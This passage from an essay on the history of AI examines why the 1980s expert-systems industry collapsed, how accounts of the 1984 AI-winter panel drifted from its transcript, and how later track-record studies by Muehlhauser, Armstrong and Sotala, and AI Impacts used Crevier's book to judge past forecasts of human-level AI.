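Phillips, who interviewed more than twenty people connected with the industry, offers a better explanation. Many founders came from universities and ran their companies as if better technology were enough to attract customers. They expected to sell software as a finished product, but customers couldn't make it work without a lot of consulting. A software company can produce another copy at almost no cost, while a consulting company has to hire more people to earn more. Venture capitalists therefore pushed the companies to sell products, even though customers needed consulting.

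The companies also tied themselves to Lisp, which few corporate programmers knew, and many were slow to move to personal computers. Phillips found that companies such as Neuron Data, which used standard languages from the start, did better than Teknowledge and Gold Hill, which switched to them late. Gold Hill had moved to personal computers early, so doing that was not enough by itself. If the weaknesses of expert systems had been the only problem, the choice of programming language should have mattered little.

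Carnegie Group's history also supports Phillips. As of 1989 it had never made a profit, but by 1992, under a president with a background in sales and marketing, it had recorded eight profitable quarters. Then it lost its defense business, which was 40 percent of its revenue, and laid off a fifth of its staff. Phillips also identifies dependence on government customers as a weakness. However, some of her interviewees had built the technology, so they had some reason to blame the business model instead.

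Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, connects the business failures to the technical ones. He argues that empty shells were not a viable product because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting and encoding the specialist's knowledge, which the customer still had to do. On this view, the same difficulty kept Phillips's companies in consulting and later made XCON expensive to maintain.

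Senator adds that expert systems often handled only a small part of a professional's job, which limited their usefulness however well they worked. A program that diagnosed diseases perfectly would have saved doctors little time, because diagnosis takes up little of their day. Anyone who estimated demand from the accuracy of medical programs, as IRD may have done in 1983, would have missed this.

James Hendler, a computer scientist who later managed a DARPA program, blamed the 1970s funding cuts for the 1980s failures. According to Wikipedia's summary of his account, companies used up the ideas from earlier basic research, and no new ones arrived in time to make expert systems less brittle. This is plausible but hard to test. In 2008 Hendler used the same argument to warn of another AI winter in the 2010s, but AI boomed that decade.

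### The 1984 panel and the chain reaction

The best-known explanation linked to Crevier, which Wikipedia cites to page 203 of his book, is a chain reaction. AI researchers become pessimistic, then the press does, then funders make severe cuts, and finally serious research ends. *AI Winter* (2021), an encyclopedia entry, credits Crevier with the idea, but a later version of Wikipedia's *AI winter* credits Schank and Minsky and says they described it at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence.

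The transcript of the panel doesn't support that. Roger Schank of Yale was a panelist, but Minsky was not, though he may have given a warning elsewhere at the meeting. Drew McDermott, who introduced the discussion, described a worst case for the next five years in which the big government projects and every startup failed, and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. He thought even a milder version was unlikely.

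Schank contradicted one step in the chain reaction by calling the press "completely and utterly irrelevant". He feared big business, because large companies were setting up AI groups with people who barely knew the subject. He expected the companies' presidents to complain to senior Defense Department officials when these groups disappointed them. John McDermott, who had developed XCON, doubted that disappointed customers would withdraw support. Ohlander put the chance of another cut like the one in speech research at "nil". The chain reaction therefore looks like Crevier's own synthesis, or one he took from a source other than the panel.

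The explanation fits the late 1980s badly. Lisp machines failed because of cheaper computers rather than pessimism. Jack Schwartz, who took over DARPA's computing office in 1987, dismissed expert systems as "clever programming" and made deep cuts in AI, based on his own judgment of the technology rather than on press coverage. Phillips shows that the press had alternated between enthusiasm and gloom since at least 1985 while money kept coming in. By her account, coverage turned permanently negative after the market had started to fall.

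The last link was also wrong, because serious research continued. The first conference on innovative applications of AI, held in 1989, accepted only systems already in use, and Senator counts thirty papers there. Researchers were also turning to machine learning and to case-based reasoning, which solves a problem by adapting the solution to a similar one.

Drew McDermott's worst case partly came true, but A History of AI goes too far in saying that it did so "almost exactly". Texas Instruments left the business, and the Pentagon's autonomous vehicle never went into service. But all four companies in the Gang of Four survived in some form into the 1990s, Japan started another computing program, and funding for AI shrank without disappearing.

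### What people could have known beforehand

Some of these causes were visible in advance, though hindsight makes all of them look obvious. McCarthy replied to Lighthill that AI researchers had recognized combinatorial explosion "from the beginning". If so, the founders knew about the main obstacle when they made their forecasts and misjudged how well heuristics would overcome it. The report on machine translation came out a year before Minsky's 1967 forecast.

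The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the most thorough early case against the forecasts. In *Alchemy and AI*, written for the RAND Corporation in 1965, he argued that early successes would not lead to general intelligence. He thought people use explicit rules mainly when they are stuck, and otherwise recognize what matters in a situation from a background of habits, bodily experience and culture. He didn't believe anyone could write all of that background down as facts and rules. In a 1986 book with his brother Stuart, he applied the argument to expert systems, whose builders were trying to write down specialists' knowledge in that form.

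AI researchers reacted to Dreyfus with hostility. Simon called his RAND paper "garbage", and Dreyfus recalled that colleagues at MIT didn't dare be seen having lunch with him. Crevier was more generous, though he endorsed only part of the critique. On page 125 he wrote that "time has proven the accuracy and perceptiveness of some of Dreyfus's comments". On page 126 he pointed out that one of the assumptions Dreyfus attacked, that brain cells work like digital switches, had few defenders left by the early 1970s. Dreyfus also underestimated what narrow programs could do. In 1965 he stressed how badly computers played chess, and soon afterward the program Mac Hack beat him.

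Dreyfus's argument was a good reason to distrust ten- and twenty-year forecasts of general intelligence, but it was much less useful for predicting when a machine would be able to do a particular task.

Warnings also came from inside the field. Schank told the 1984 panel that Eugene Charniak, another AI researcher, had accused him ten years earlier of promising too much. Schank had replied that he thought he could do it all in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the panel. "I haven't done them."

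The threat to Lisp machines was easier to foresee than the cost of upkeep, because the performance of ordinary chips had been improving at a fairly steady rate for years. John McDermott knew XCON better than almost anyone, but the four kinds of false expectation he described to the panel did not include the cost of keeping a system up to date. They were about what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how often projects would succeed, and how well the finished systems would perform.

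### Common sense by 2020

Crevier himself predicted that computers would be able to reason with common sense "by 2020 or so", according to the notice in Publishers Weekly. Burton writes that Crevier ended the book by asking whether people were creating the next species of intelligent life on Earth, a question he expected to be a major concern of the twenty-first century.

Crevier named the ability that earlier programs had lacked, and he forecast 27 years ahead where Simon and Newell had forecast ten. He didn't specify a test. The closest thing to one is the Winograd schema, a kind of puzzle that the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. In a typical puzzle, the solver reads that a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and has to say what is too big. Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer. Grammar doesn't help, so the solver has to know something about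 putting objects into containers.

Guessing gets about half of these puzzles right. In a 2016 contest the best program scored 58 percent. By 2019 programs had reached about 90 percent on the original set, but they did worse on WinoGrande, a larger set that researchers had filtered to remove accidental clues. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored about 78 percent on WinoGrande in 2020, compared with 94 percent for people.

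GPT-3 also made mistakes that no sensible adult would make. In August 2020 the AI critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis asked it to continue a story about a thirsty person who accidentally adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 wrote that the person drank it and died. Read strictly, Crevier's forecast had not come true by 2020, though machines were much closer to fulfilling it than they had been four years before.

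In March 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent on WinoGrande and 95.3 percent on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene, on which people score 95.6. Some of the questions had probably leaked into its training text, so the scores may slightly overstate its ability. But models have improved a great deal since then, and by December 2026 tests like these no longer distinguish the best models from people. Crevier predicted that computers would reason with common sense, which doesn't require a robot that can pack the suitcase. On that reading his forecast came true about three years late, or on time if his "or so" covers three years.

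The programs that did it learned from enormous amounts of ordinary text. The most ambitious attempt in the 1980s to give computers common sense was Cyc, a project to write everyday knowledge down in formal statements. Senator describes large language models as another way of capturing knowledge, without anyone coding it by hand. This lends some support to Dreyfus's doubts about rules, but it also shows that a digital computer could get past them.

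## How studies of past AI forecasts have used the book, 2012 to 2026

By the 2010s, people trying to predict when human-level AI would arrive wanted to know how earlier predictions had fared. Several produced track-record studies, which collect past forecasts and judge how they turned out or what can be learned from them. Muehlhauser's 2016 study draws most directly on Crevier. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, which was investigating the risks of advanced AI.

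Muehlhauser had heard the argument that current forecasts were probably too optimistic because AI had a long record of hype. To test it, he read or skimmed several histories, including Crevier's, and traced many of the published predictions to their original sources to read them in context. He also tried to work out what he would have believed at the time.

### What Muehlhauser took from Crevier

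Muehlhauser concluded that optimism about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers often exaggerate it. His examples of exaggeration are Simon's twenty-year forecast, which people quote without its economic context, and the Life quotation, which he doubts partly because of what Crevier reports on page 96.

He also found, relying heavily on Crevier, that few experts after about 1973 discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Crevier wrote in his preface that the techniques of the 1960s and early 1970s had proved useful only on carefully simplified problems. He called the AI of the late 1970s "older and wiser", though the intelligent machine seemed no closer than it had been a decade earlier (p. 196). He also wrote that when the field revived, some older researchers warned younger ones against claiming too much (p. 144).

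The date of 1973 is approximate. Danny Hillis remembered "explosive growth" when he first visited MIT's AI laboratory as a freshman in 1974, and said the problems looked harder when he joined as a graduate student a few years later. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher who also wrote a history of the field, called 1975 to 1985 "boomtimes", but he was describing funding and excitement about applications, which can grow while researchers become more modest about human-level AI.

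Crevier's book also contains Moravec's story of researchers who promised DARPA more with every proposal, which doesn't sound like caution. Both accounts can be true if researchers stopped predicting human-level AI but went on overselling particular projects. Muehlhauser quotes a 1982 Fortune article in which Patrick Winston said that when money was hard to get, researchers had been "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration". Winston said this about a decade before Crevier's book came out, so Moravec's account was more than hindsight.

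Muehlhauser thinks the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about narrow, commercially useful programs. He quotes a recollection, which he attributes to Crevier, of reading at the time that broad AI might be many years away but that programs able to capture a specialist's decisions seemed close. One person's memory is weak evidence of an industry's mood, but the press coverage is consistent with it. The 1982 Fortune article opened by comparing machine intelligence to the Industrial Revolution, but was mostly about how hard it was to build even simple programs. A 1984 article by the same writer reported Minsky and Schank's view that expert systems mostly used twenty-year-old techniques, which cheaper computers had made practical.

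The collapse of the expert systems business was a failure of sales forecasts, and shouldn't count as a second failed forecast of human-level AI. Someone who expected human-level AI in fifty years had no reason to change that estimate when Lisp machines stopped selling. The main exception is Japan's Fifth Generation project, which promised machines that would reason like people.

### Who is missing from a history

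A history is a poor sample of forecasts because historians choose material that influenced events or makes a good story, and a bold prediction that failed often does both. They can't quote a researcher who expected human-level AI to take eighty years but never put that on record. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early AI publications don't mention how soon the field would reach human-level AI, and he suggests that skeptics had less reason than optimists to write about it.

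The best check on this is the 1972 survey of sixty-seven computer scientists, most of whom expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. The British AI researcher Donald Michie reported it in 1973. However, according to *Michie Survey*, a summary by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, Michie gave few details of the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself. The survey also seems to have offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so anyone who expected thirty-five had to choose one or the other.

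Even so, the respondents were less optimistic than the people who made public forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* looks at six public forecasts from before 1980. All six put human-level AI less than thirty years away, and thirty years was the median for public forecasts from all periods. If the early forecasters had been no more optimistic than the later ones, each would have had an even chance of falling below the median, and the chance of all six doing so would have been one in 64. The median answer in Michie's survey was fifty years, and only two of ten surveys since 2005 had a longer median. Part of the gap between the survey and the public forecasts may be due to timing, since most of the forecasts came before the survey and optimism may have been fading by 1972.

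The survey's forecasts have also held up better. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, pointed out that almost three quarters of them had not yet proved wrong. The fifty-year mark passed in 2022 without human-level AI, so the 32 percent who chose fifty years were also too optimistic. The largest group, the 42 percent who said more than fifty years, was right at least about the first fifty, but historians would have had little reason to quote them.

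Histories can also make the optimists look simpler than they were. Muehlhauser went to the writings of I. J. Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, and found a whole series of forecasts:

- In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2". That gives a range from about 1972 to 1989.
- In 1962 he named 1978, at a cost of somewhere between $50 million and $5 billion.
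- In 1965 he thought it more likely than not that an "ultraintelligent machine", far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would exist by the end of the century.
- In 1970 he moved the date for such a machine to about 1994, give or take ten years.

All of these forecasts failed. But Good usually gave a range or a probability, which Simon and Minsky did not, and he revised his forecasts. His central date in 1970 was sixteen years later than the one he gave in 1962, and quoting only the 1962 forecast leaves out this change.

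Muehlhauser uses Claude Shannon as his example of a cautious founder of AI. On a 1961 panel, Shannon said that efficient machines for recognizing patterns or translating languages might need a new type of computer in which groups of components would share each function, as in the brain. He didn't know how to design one. In 1963 he wrote that he did not expect spectacular results from brain-like networks within a decade or two, unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology.

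Shannon's remark about a science-fiction robot in ten or fifteen years comes from CBS's *The Thinking Machine* (1961), a television film in which he appeared with several other scientists. A transcript of an excerpt identifies the speaker only as "Scientist 2", but the attribution to Shannon is probably right, because Melanie Mitchell, who quotes the remark in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, took it from a video made for his centennial. If Shannon did say it, he was bolder on television than among his colleagues, and Muehlhauser, who doesn't mention the film, makes him look a little too cautious.

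Muehlhauser found no other AI scientist of the period who had published a pessimistic forecast, so the evidence that some founders were skeptical is weak. The 1972 survey is much better evidence that many ordinary researchers were skeptical.

### Armstrong and Sotala's collection

A systematic search for predictions depends less on what one historian found memorable. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, two researchers at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), searched the literature and assembled 257 predictions about AI, the earliest from 1950. Of these, 95 were predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong and Sotala analyzed those 95 in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012).

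Stuart Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year so that he could compare them. He used the midpoint of a range, the year a forecaster gave a 50 percent chance, or the median answer of a group. If a forecaster had dated only a weaker or stronger kind of AI, Armstrong used that date unchanged. In *AI timeline prediction data*, he said that he had included his own 2007 forecast of AI in 2207, classed it as a non-expert's, and no longer believed it.

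These rules allowed all the forecasts to appear on one graph, but much of the detail was lost. Good's range of seventeen years became a single year. Michie's survey of sixty-seven computer scientists counted as one forecast, with the same weight as a forecast by one magazine journalist.

The forecasts were scattered over many decades, but more than a third predicted human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead, which gives some support to the joke that AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the 55 forecasts they could check fell within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

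Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like those of non-experts, but this was a mistake. Grace (2016) explained in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded whether a prediction rested on "expert authority", not whether the person making it was an expert. Good, Moravec and three others appeared in both the expert and non-expert groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, but by then they had repeated the finding in a 2014 paper. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, 54 percent of those from people working specifically on general AI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent of those from other AI researchers. The groups seemed to differ, though the numbers were small.

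Armstrong and Sotala also compared the fifteen forecasts whose dates had already passed with the whole collection. The two groups looked much alike, so they inferred that current forecasts probably had the same faults. AI Impacts objected that failed forecasts are not a fair sample of old ones, because forecasts with short timelines fail first.

Suppose that in 1985, 1995 and 2005 equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By 2012, the ten-year forecasts from 1985 and 1995 had failed, along with the twenty-year forecasts from 1985. The average range of the failed forecasts was about 13 years, compared with 20 for all the forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have shorter ranges than the rest even if forecasting habits haven't changed, and a close match between them suggests that habits did change. AI Impacts provides a better reason for concern. It directly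 compared forecasts from before and after 2000 and found them very similar, so if the methods behind the older forecasts were bad, that counts somewhat against the newer ones.

The collection has its own selection bias. Muehlhauser sorted 65 of its forecasts into four groups: 5 from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a circle of futurists who met on mailing lists in the 1990s, 23 from interviews that Alexander Kruel conducted in 2011 and 2012, and 29 others. These add up to 75, which is 10 too many. The last group should probably be 19, because he also says that the first three make up about 70 percent of the forecasts, and their total of 46 is 71 percent of 65.

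The founders' era, which Crevier covers in detail, supplies only five of the collection's forecasts. Most of the rest come from people whom the collectors could easily find. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky had been active on one of the futurists' mailing lists, and most of Kruel's interviews appeared on a website that MIRI had created. Muehlhauser warns against drawing strong conclusions from such a sample, but he cites the fact that it has only three forecasts from 1971 to 1992 as evidence that the expert systems boom was not about human-level AI. He also says he came across several forecasts that the collection had missed, so the low count may be partly due to an incomplete search.

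Crevier and the collection both show the founders as too optimistic. Their agreement is weak confirmation, because the collection's early forecasts come from the same small group of outspoken people.

### Could anyone have known?

In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) looked closely at a few famous predictions instead of counting many. To grade the inventor Ray Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2009 more carefully, they split them into 172 statements, on which nine volunteers made 531 judgments. About 43 percent of the judgments were "true" or "weakly true". Reviews that Kurzweil had commissioned gave him 102 out of 108 or 127 out of 147. Nobody has graded the founders' forecasts this way, and it would be hard to do because there are so few of them and most lack a clear test.

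Armstrong and colleagues also compared Hubert Dreyfus's 1965 critique with the proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth meeting. The meeting's four organizers, including Shannon, knew more about computers than almost anyone, and they had broken the problem into sensible parts. Dreyfus was a philosopher with no background in AI. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that, by any reasonable standard of the time, people should have trusted the organizers, who turned out to be badly wrong.

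Muehlhauser is more hopeful. He guesses that if he had studied the subject for less than fifteen hours and talked mostly with optimists, he might well have believed them. With more than forty hours, he thinks he would probably have come to share the doubts of Shannon and of John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. Pierce had told the 1961 panel that he was no expert on computers, and McCarthy called his general picture of the subject "almost completely false". When Minsky offered to bet that an IBM 704 could eventually read handwriting faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?"

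Muehlhauser admits that hindsight may bias his estimate of his own judgment. But Pierce did resist the optimists in 1961, four years before Dreyfus wrote, so an intelligent outsider didn't have to accept the founders' timetable. The 2014 paper is right that credentials were a bad guide, but people could still ask the founders how long their promises would take and notice that they had no good answer.

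### Crevier at second hand

Other studies make little use of Crevier. Armstrong and Sotala don't cite him, though they do cite Darrach's Life article as an example of a claim that AI was just around the corner. Their collection also has an entry for Darrach under "expert authority", and Grace lists that entry among the dubious ones. They could have avoided this mistake by reading Crevier, who had reported Minsky's denial nineteen years earlier.

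In their 2014 paper, Armstrong and colleagues cite both Darrach and Crevier, but use Crevier only to quote his partly favorable verdict on Dreyfus. They give no page number and leave "History of the" out of the book's title. They may have taken the quotation from another work, though the omission from the title could be a slip.

Mitchell doesn't cite Crevier either. She quotes Simon and Minsky from the original books, with page numbers, which is better practice than quoting a history. But she drops the clause about the compartments of intellect from Minsky's 1967 sentence, as American Heritage did. She also shortens Drew McDermott's opening remarks from the 1984 panel. McDermott said that older researchers were uneasy because of "the worry that perhaps expectations about AI are too high". In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* the quotation begins at "Perhaps", so the worry he attributed to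 older researchers reads as his own warning.

Mitchell used this history to argue in 2021 that the cycle of AI springs and winters was likely to continue. By December 2026 no new winter had come. She gave no date, so her forecast can't yet be called wrong, but it is as vague as some of the founders' forecasts she criticizes.

In May 2016 the ACM Digital Library, a database of computing research, listed only 16 citations of Crevier's book. The database leaves out most work outside computing, but the number is still small for a book that supplies so many familiar stories about AI. Many readers now find those stories in Wikipedia, which cites him by page for Licklider's funding, XCON and the chain reaction behind an AI winter. Retellings sometimes omit the credit to Crevier, as happened with the chain reaction.

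By 2026 the discussion had moved largely to surveys, prediction markets and trends in computing power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed these methods for RAND. Language models drafted most of the text, and people directed and checked the work. The review's summary cites only a recent survey of AI researchers and doesn't mention Crevier or the founders' forecasts.

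Another complaint in the summary is that the field lacks resolved forecasts for checking calibration, which is whether events that a forecaster called 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Simon's and Minsky's failed forecasts can't be used for this because they gave no probabilities, and it seems the people in Michie's survey didn't either. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found a similar problem with long-range forecasts in general. Many were too imprecise to judge, and even when the wording was clear, the information needed to check it could be hard to find.
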